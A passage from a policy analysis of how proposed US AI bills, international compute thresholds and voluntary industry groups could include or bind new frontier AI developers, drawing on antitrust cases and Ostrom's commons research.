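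The July version of the bill gave the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Under the protections described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

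Those powers are meant for emergencies. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a newcomer would not have to show beforehand that its model met one. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, the developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model that nobody had examined would stay off the market.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by regulating development itself. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety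 Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Sara Jacobs describes the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a fast follower could reach today's frontier and pass it before the rules applied.

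Testing capacity may limit the effect of these bills as much as their wording does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues of a similar proposal that a testing requirement works only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. That argument weakens as newcomers arrive. If CAISI had to place evaluators in 30 companies, it would need several times as many evaluators as it would for five, and a newcomer waiting for a test would fall months behind competitors that had already passed.

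None of the three bills is law. If they don't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Senators have also negotiated over a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

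### How low a treaty would have to go

Proposals for international limits differ greatly in what they would allow. Four from 2025 give specific figures: Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten set out the four proposals' thresholds for training compute.

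| Proposal | Monitoring or a licence above (FLOP) | Prohibited above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the limit in the first two proposals and need a licence under the others. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' proposal but fall below every threshold in the other three. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or about two ordinary AI servers.

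A low limit catches efficient newcomers, but inspectors then have to find much smaller data centres. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, again assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | Power needed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
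| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, largely from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government actively conceals it. Spreading training over many sites may make detection even harder.

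Inspectors therefore have a fair chance of enforcing a prohibition at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but a poor one at 10^24. But the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and an employee could report a secret project that satellite images don't reveal.

Tracking new chips would ease the problem over time. If every chip made after a treaty took effect went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for older chips, which would eventually wear out or become obsolete. Governments therefore have good reason to start tracking chips early, even before they agree on a limit. Tracking would not address newcomers who use ordinary consumer chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

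### What a compute lead still buys

Choosing a compute limit gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a prohibition at 10^27 would not have covered them. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, as estimated earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could then train it in 81 days, at a site that satellites would probably miss.

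A frontier developer uses its chips for experiments and failed attempts as well as for the final training run. Suppose a newcomer needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the final run and nine times as much for the other work, making 5 × 10^26 in all. This would take about four years with 10,000 H100s, but under five months with 100,000. A newcomer with the smaller cluster can produce one good model, but by the time it finishes the research behind that model, the leading developers will have much better ones.

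A developer with more chips can also run more copies of a finished model. This matters if the copies do research, search software for flaws or work for paying customers. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's chips might train an equally good model but be able to run only a tenth as many copies. Controls on the total number of chips can therefore limit what a newcomer does with a frontier model even when they don't prevent it from training one.

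Chip controls probably slow a new entrant that has to discover its own methods more than they slow a follower that can copy them. To slow a follower, the leading developers would also have to control who can collect answers from their models. They can close a suspicious customer's account without a government's permission, but they first have to identify it.

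## Bringing newcomers in: voluntary groups and their terms of entry

The leading developers can ask a newcomer to join a voluntary arrangement, but they can't refuse it a licence. Three such arrangements already exist: the Frontier Model Forum, a set of commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Their terms of entry are very different, and none can make a newcomer join.

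### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and all six companies signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign it.

The Forum's founding announcement opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Outsiders can check the first condition by comparing a model with those widely deployed for at least a year, but whether a commitment to safety is "strong" is much more a matter of opinion.

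DeepSeek's R1 would have passed the capability comparison in January 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 six months later, but the Forum could not require either company to apply. A company still training its first frontier model cannot join, because applicants must already have deployed one.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

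The British government's published list includes all six Forum members and xAI. The other nine are Mistral, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Naver, Samsung, China's Zhipu, and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, bringing the total to 20.

Companies only had to sign to join, so the list never reliably showed who was at the frontier. Inflection signed two months after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on the list, though DeepSeek signed a similar Chinese pledge that December.

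Open entry brought in some companies that the Forum lacks, but getting them to keep their promises was harder. In December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Zhipu was not one of them, and less than a year later it released the open-weight model that American officials called the most capable so far at cyberattacks. Anthropic welcomed the commitments before the Paris summit, but argued that governments needed to make companies be transparent about their plans.

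### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was sitting next to him. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, agreed to it at a lunch on 29 September. OpenAI's president signed for that company. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

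*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties and carried no penalties.

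At a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, in early December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the whole industry could join the accord, but the published terms, as Mascellino summarises them, include no procedure for admitting another company. Amazon, for example, released Ergo two days before the White House published the deadlines, and none of them applies to the company.

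The list might grow the way an earlier set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House did. Seven companies made those commitments in July 2023, eight more did so that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). Each company joined when both it and the government were ready, which is a slow way to add a developer that may need only months to reach the frontier.

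The table compares the memberships. The Forum column gives the companies that signed its 2025 agreement.

| Developer | Forum | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes, joined later | Yes |
| Mistral, Zhipu | No | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | No | Yes, joined later | No |
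| DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No |

Only four companies belong to all three. The two developers that most surprised the industry, DeepSeek and Moonshot, belong to none.

### Who the slowdown proposals would cover

Membership matters more if the members agree to slow down, because they then give up something that an outsider can take. Several people proposed this in 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan with three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation, which include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed at the end of that month that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human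 ability, and pass each one only with adequate safeguards. (The Next Web reported the proposal, whose suggested yardstick is pretraining loss.)

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project propose that the US government impose limits. Two of them developed one approach further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Companies would log everything they use their chips for, publish the share of computing power going to each use about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check the figures.

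| Proposal | Who is covered | How a later arrival is added |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September: evaluators inside companies | Anthropic, by its own promise | It makes the same promise, or a government requires it |
| Amodei, September: common limits | Frontier companies in democracies | It agrees to the limits, possibly with government support |
| Amodei, November: legislation | Developers that meet the law's definition | Automatically, when it meets the definition |
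| Altman and Brockman | Developers that agree | It agrees |
| Dean and Larsen | At first, companies that publish a framework under California's SB 53 | Automatically, when SB 53 requires a framework |
| Lifland and colleagues | US companies developing AI above a chosen capability level | Automatically, if the rule covers the whole country |

Rules can bind newcomers automatically only if a government is involved, and even then only those who fit the legal definition. SB 53 requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so Dean and Larsen's starting point would miss a well-funded start-up that has no revenue yet. Anthropic's proposed law is meant to keep the definition up to date. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that officials would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capability instead of compute.

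A missed newcomer could seriously damage such a scheme. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company normally spends 66 percent of its compute on making models more capable, and a slowdown cuts this to 20 percent. A newcomer outside the scheme could still spend 66 percent, so it could match the leader's capability research with about 30 percent (20/66) of the leader's chips. Before the slowdown, it would have needed as many chips as the leader. The newcomer would not catch up at once, because the leader would still have its earlier discoveries and its best models.

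Lifland and colleagues offer four options, and newcomers affect each of them differently. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which would also stop a newcomer if it applied to everyone above the chosen capability level. Another would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research they publish. A start-up with no customers yet could hardly comply unless it rented out most of its chips or the rule exempted it.

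The third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This is easier for a newcomer, which could rent or download an old model.

The last option, and the one they consider ideal, is a limit on the risk that each company may create, with independent assessors to estimate it. As an example they mention less than 1 percent existential risk a month. A limit for each company does not limit the total, however. If *n* companies each ran exactly that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month would be:

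1 − 0.99^*n*

The total is 4.9 percent with five companies and 9.6 percent with ten. To hold it at 4.9 percent after five newcomers arrived, the regulator would have to cut each company's allowance to about half a percent. The founders of a fishery face the same problem when a new member wants a share of the catch. The regulator could at least make room for newcomers by law, instead of waiting for the existing companies to agree.

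### Why an outsider might join

A new developer usually has a small security team, so information may be the most useful thing a group can offer it. Under the Forum's 2025 agreement, members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. A newcomer that learns how criminals attacked OpenAI's model can protect its own before it faces the same attack. But members may not want to share such details with a company they suspect of distilling their models.

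Newcomers may also join a voluntary group to help them recruit skilled staff. Amodei describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but his account is plausible while a few thousand researchers can choose where they work. Some people at newer companies also want coordination for its own sake. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and added that he would like developers to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

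Business customers could make membership a condition of buying. A bank that can't judge a model's safety itself might accept an audit or a group's certificate. Insurers could encourage membership by charging members less or refusing to cover anyone else, and they would have a financial reason to check that the certificate reflected a model's safety. Neither customers nor insurers would have much influence over a developer that gives its weights away or sells mainly in countries where nobody asks for the certificate.

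Governments can also reward companies that join. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that any provider of general-purpose models may sign. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission promised them less paperwork. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

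In Washington the reward is mostly access to officials. The task force that met the accord's signatories adopted a charter in October that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force will consult frontier developers and has commissioned a study of cyber, biological and control risks. A company in those talks can influence rules it may later have to follow. If officials are also deciding which models may be released, a good relationship with them matters even more.

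Access to chips would be the strongest incentive for newcomers to join, since nearly all of them need chips. A treaty could make that access conditional on following safety rules. Nvidia, the main seller, has already signed the accord, but it has not promised to sell only to companies that follow it, and it would lose customers if it did. The other signatories would also take a serious legal risk if they agreed with Nvidia that it would stop selling chips to their competitors.

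These incentives are not enough for some developers. A fast follower that has its own chips and competes on price may gain more from the leaders' restraint than from anything they could share with it. A military programme has little need for customers, insurance or a good reputation.

### Joining for the label

A newcomer may also join a group without changing how it behaves. The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The industry's American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. The programme was compulsory for the association's members but not for other chemical companies, so researchers could compare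 the two groups.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. This way, a company would not look bad merely because its products were dirty to make. Companies in the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable outsiders to begin with, and they were also larger and better known. After the programme started, they did not clean up faster than outsiders, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

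King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. At that time the association did not publish each member's performance, require outside inspection or expel anyone. A dirty company could therefore share the programme's good name without paying for improvements, and a clean company gained little from belonging alongside dirty ones. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method and estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent.

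These studies are limited because companies chose whether to belong, and something the researchers couldn't see may have affected both that choice and the pollution. Reported emissions also leave out accidents, such as the one at Bhopal. Still, two methods found no sign that the programme worked in its early years, and the association later made outside certification compulsory.

The Seoul commitments look much like early Responsible Care, with easy entry, rules whose details each company sets for itself, and no expulsion. The White House Accord improves on this by requiring external auditors, but each company hires its own, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's proposed law would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent such "evaluator shopping". The law would also require a risk report at least every six months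 and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, which would make it easier to spot a company that had joined but wasn't keeping its commitments.

### Nuclear operators already had licences

The American nuclear industry built a much stronger group after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the country's electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated a nuclear power plant joined.

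INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, spend a couple of weeks at each plant about every two years and then grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, with the executives of the lowest-graded plants in the room. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

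Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. He also shows how much INPO's influence owed to the government. INPO complained for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

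INPO could also identify all its possible members, because nobody may operate a commercial reactor in the United States without a federal licence. Getting a licence takes years, so INPO would know about any newcomer long before its reactor started. The companies were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was seldom helping a direct competitor. Frontier developers have good reason to fear that an accident at one company would harm them all, but they compete fiercely, and no licensing system identifies newcomers in advance.

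Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want something closer to a compulsory group. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA. Without a similar law, an AI authority would still depend on voluntary membership. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the White House Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable to self-regulation but still finds important questions unanswered.

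### When competitors control the door

A group that turns companies away faces antitrust risk, because the law forbids competitors to combine against their rivals. The leading American case on admission concerns the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative through which newspapers share news. By the early 1940s it had more than 1,200 members, and its by-laws forbade them to pass AP news to nonmembers.

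The Associated Press's board could simply admit a newspaper that competed with no existing member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the whole membership and had to pay 10 percent of all the regular fees that its direct competitors had paid since 1900. For a morning paper in New York, that came to more than $1.4 million. When the new *Chicago Sun* applied, the rival *Chicago Tribune* opposed it and the members voted it down.

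In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The AP argued that it had no monopoly, since newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Court answered that members were still using their combined power to hold back competitors, which was enough to violate the Act. Under the court order, the AP could still set conditions for membership, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with existing members.

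An AI group could follow the same rule. It may require safety tests, secure storage of weights and a share of the costs. It should not let OpenAI veto a company because that company sells a cheaper chatbot, or charge a newcomer for years of the founders' research. A vague condition such as a "strong commitment" to safety is risky because members could use it to reject a competitor, and a court would find it hard to determine their real reason.

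Later cases leave a group some freedom. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. Judges look at whether the group has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete. Rivals probably don't need a monthly meeting on good practice, but they might need early warning of attacks, and they almost certainly need chips.

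Two more Supreme Court decisions limit what members may agree to do. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and said that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was too. Each AI developer can therefore close the account of a customer that it suspects of distillation, but a joint decision to shut that company out would carry much more legal risk. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low prices lead to unsafe buildings, but competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. An agreement between developers to slow down would risk the same ruling, which fits Amodei's admission that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

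Congress can solve much of this by authorising a group and supervising it. FINRA may reject an unqualified brokerage firm, but the firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency with no commercial interest in the outcome. An AI group with a similar appeal process could be stricter than one whose members make the final decision.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

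Critics of safety rules often say that the leading developers want them in order to keep others out. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit it. Safety rules can keep others out even if no one intends it, because many safety costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose that audits, reports and evaluators cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10 percent for a start-up that spends $100 million.

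Amodei usually replies that the rules should spare companies below the frontier. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly stressed that regulation should reduce the hurdles for small, new AI companies. This answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for the few that a safety group most needs to bring in. A small company with an excellent model must either pay the $10 million or go unsupervised. A government could pay for the company's tests or charge fees in proportion to spending, and neither would require a weaker test.

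The better reply is that rules can be open to everyone on the same terms, as the AP's membership rules had to be after 1945. If a group must admit any newcomer that passes a published test, and someone other than the newcomer's competitors marks it, the leaders can't use the rules to pick their rivals. The leaders would have to pass the same test, though they may still benefit from the rules because they have the staff to comply with them.

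Even equal terms may favor the incumbents who write them. The accord's six signatories will meet to set standards that later companies may have to accept, and they could in good faith choose whatever they already do. The demand for an independent board committee, for example, suits a company the size of Google better than a laboratory of 40 people. The signatories could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing drafts and letting Amazon, Mistral and smaller developers comment before the standards become final.

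## Can a self-governing group exclude or bind newcomers it cannot see coming?

A group of AI developers can publish fair terms and admit everyone who meets them, but some developers will never apply. A short argument suggests that the members can't reliably keep such developers out or hold them to the group's rules:

1. To exclude or bind a newcomer, a group must either identify it in time or rely on a general rule, meaning one that covers anyone who crosses a stated line and that somebody enforces.
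2. The group will not identify some newcomers in time.
3. The group has no authority over non-members, so it can't enforce a general rule against them.
4. Governments and suppliers do have power over non-members, but their power has limits too.

So no self-governing group can, alone, exclude or bind every newcomer.

"In time" means while the group can still affect whether the newcomer's model does serious harm. The conclusion is narrow, because a group that kept out nine newcomers in ten would still fail this test. The conclusion's importance depends on how much damage the tenth newcomer could do.

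### Laws that apply to people nobody foresaw

A law can bind companies that don't exist when it is passed. California's SB 53, for example, will apply to a company founded next year if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A group that fears unknown newcomers could therefore ask for a law instead of trying to identify them.

Under this argument, an enforced general rule can substitute for spotting the newcomer, but the hard part is enforcing it. At Castellón, an irrigation community in medieval Spain, guards and farmers brought cases that led to 441 fines in 1443. Ostrom (1990) estimates in *Governing the Commons* that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, and that recorded thefts came to less than 1 percent of these. Fines of a few pennies at most were enough because guards patrolled the canals, neighbours watched one another, and a thief had to go on living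 there.

An AI developer in another country has no such neighbours, so deterring it depends more on the penalty. Suppose a company expects to gain $200 million by breaking a rule and sees a one-in-five chance that officials will find out. It has a financial reason to obey only if the penalty exceeds $1 billion. A court could collect that from a company with offices, customers and data centres in the court's country, but not from a developer that has none of these there.

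Officials also need staff and clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal proposal that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute also mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

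### Picking out the newcomers that matter

Most newcomers can't hide completely, because they need money, chips and staff. Industry watchers knew about both xAI and DeepSeek well before either reached the frontier. A group would therefore probably see many newcomers coming, but it would also notice many organisations that never reach the frontier.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations have enough chips and engineers to try to reach the frontier, and that five of them will succeed within a year. Suppose also that the group has good analysts, who flag 80 percent of the real newcomers and only 10 percent of the rest. They would flag four real newcomers and nine or ten other organisations, so fewer than a third of their warnings would be right, and they would still miss one newcomer. Any attempt to predict rare events is prone to false alarms in this way. The group could investigate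 every flagged organisation, but it has no right to see their records.

Some newcomers give even less warning, such as a secret state programme or a company that retrains an open-weight model on chips it already owns. People inside the leading companies don't think they can deal with such newcomers. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of those companies signed, states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole frontier.

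### Does a lead give the group enough time?

The leading developers might reply that they need little warning, because they will reach a dangerous capability months before anyone else. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can respond:

time to spare = follower's lag − (months to detect + months to decide + months to act)

The table compares how long three responses would take with the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, which is four to 14 months and averages seven. The response times are invented, except for the 18 months before most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start.

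| Response | Detect | Decide | Act | Total months | Spare with a 4-month lag | Spare with a 7-month lag | Spare with a 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members warn one another and close suspicious accounts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 | +4 | +11 |
| A government uses a power it already has | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | +1 | +8 |
| Congress passes a new law | 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 | −26 | −23 | −16 |

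A typical lead is long enough for the quick responses but far too short for a new law. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On that timeline, a follower seven months behind would reach the same capability between October 2027 and April 2028. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but those measures would start too late even if the capability arrived two months after his latest date.

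The calculation also assumes that the group starts responding as soon as a leader has the capability. If nobody notices a newcomer until it releases its model, the lead is already gone, and the group can only decide and act after the danger has begun.

Fisheries have had the same problem with timing. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues warn that fleets can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. The economist Mancur Olson coined the term "roving bandits". The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* explains that in fishing the term means long-distance harvesters, and the markets behind them, that have no connection with a place and so no reason to conserve its fish. Berkes and colleagues conclude that only institutions with broad authority and a global perspective can give roving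 bandits a reason to conserve.

Leaders can still use their time to prepare for a newcomer without knowing who it will be. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. As with a delayed open-weight release, developers could fix software flaws before a follower's model can exploit them. This limits the harm a newcomer can do, but it doesn't exclude or bind anyone.

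### Acting without authority

A private group's rules are promises among its members, so they don't bind outsiders. But a group can sometimes exclude people over whom it has no legal authority, as the lobster fishers of Maine did by cutting outsiders' traps loose.

The fishers could see an intruder's buoys from their own boats, and the penalty, a lost trap, was small and local. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be breaking into a newcomer's computers or damaging its data centre. Both are serious crimes, and doing either to a state programme could start an international conflict. Members can put milder pressure on a newcomer through its reputation, recruits and customers, but this works only if the newcomer cares about them.

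The members could ask a government for more power, or at least for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for such an exemption a ruse. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the criticism that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Government supervision, like the SEC's supervision of FINRA, would partly answer these critics.

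### When members control what newcomers need

Some members may be able to exclude or bind newcomers without legal authority, because newcomers depend on them. Google rents out chips, Nvidia sells them, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models that followers want to distil.

This is a serious objection, because a supplier that joins the group brings its power over the firms that depend on it. A start-up that can get chips only from Google can't train a model unless Google agrees. Members can also restrict access to their models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described the company's refusal to serve firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. Lifland and colleagues point out that if the leaders slow down, followers will also have less capable models to copy.

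However, this only works if a newcomer has no alternatives. It might rent chips from a company outside the group, use chips it already owns, or download open weights. If the members all agreed to refuse to deal with it, they would also risk an antitrust case.

A country with far more chips than its rival may still be unable to stop that rival from training a frontier model. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis that Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Suppose Nvidia's capacity equalled 5 million H100 chips. Huawei's 4 percent would then equal 200,000, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 14 days at the speed assumed earlier for hidden clusters. Huawei's customers would have other uses for most of those chips, and a developer also needs compute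 for experiments, but the weaker side might still be able to train a frontier model despite a 25-fold disadvantage in total capacity. The article also reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly by smuggling chips and renting American ones in foreign data centres. Suppliers and governments can therefore make getting chips slower and more expensive for a determined newcomer, but they can't be sure of keeping the newcomer out.

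### What Ostrom asked of governments

Ostrom never expected groups to manage entirely alone. Her seventh design principle is that outside governments don't challenge users' right to devise their own institutions. If they do, anyone who dislikes a local rule can go to an official and try to get it overturned. In the Ingram and Hong volume, Ostrom reports that groups without government recognition have lasted for long periods, but only by changing their rules when nearly all members agreed, because a few outvoted members could otherwise call in the authorities.

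Governments can also undermine a group by helping newcomers. In Bodrum, Turkey, officials encouraged some fishers to build large trawlers in the 1970s and rarely enforced a rule that kept trawlers three miles from shore. The trawlers' early profits attracted more boats, until the fleet as a whole cost more to run than it earned. A local cooperative tried to settle conflicts but had disappeared by 1983.

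Elsewhere, governments gave groups more active help. In the 1940s, the cities and companies that pumped groundwater from the Raymond Basin, near Los Angeles, negotiated a reduction in pumping. One company refused to sign, but a California court imposed the reduction on it.

So the word "alone" in the argument's conclusion sets a higher standard than Ostrom did. This objection would defeat an argument that developers can't govern themselves, because they could write the rules and check one another while a government dealt with outsiders, much as courts did for the pumpers.

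A group of AI developers would need more from a government than most of Ostrom's long-lived groups did. Ostrom found that in those cases no outside authority was present enough to help with day-to-day enforcement. The users watched the resource themselves and mainly needed officials to respect their arrangements. AI developers can't watch the data centres of companies that haven't joined, so they would need officials to find outsiders and act against them.

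Ostrom later welcomed a change to the clear-boundaries principle that makes this need explicit. Two other scholars, Morrow and Hull, had seen development projects with well-defined boundaries that the users couldn't enforce, and proposed adding that users must be "able to effectively defend the resource from outsiders". None of the existing AI groups meets that condition.

Legal recognition alone would not meet it either. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the right to organise as legal recognition of trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences. These could help people who jointly own a model or a dataset, but would give them no power over a company that trains its own model.

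### Why a few outsiders can matter

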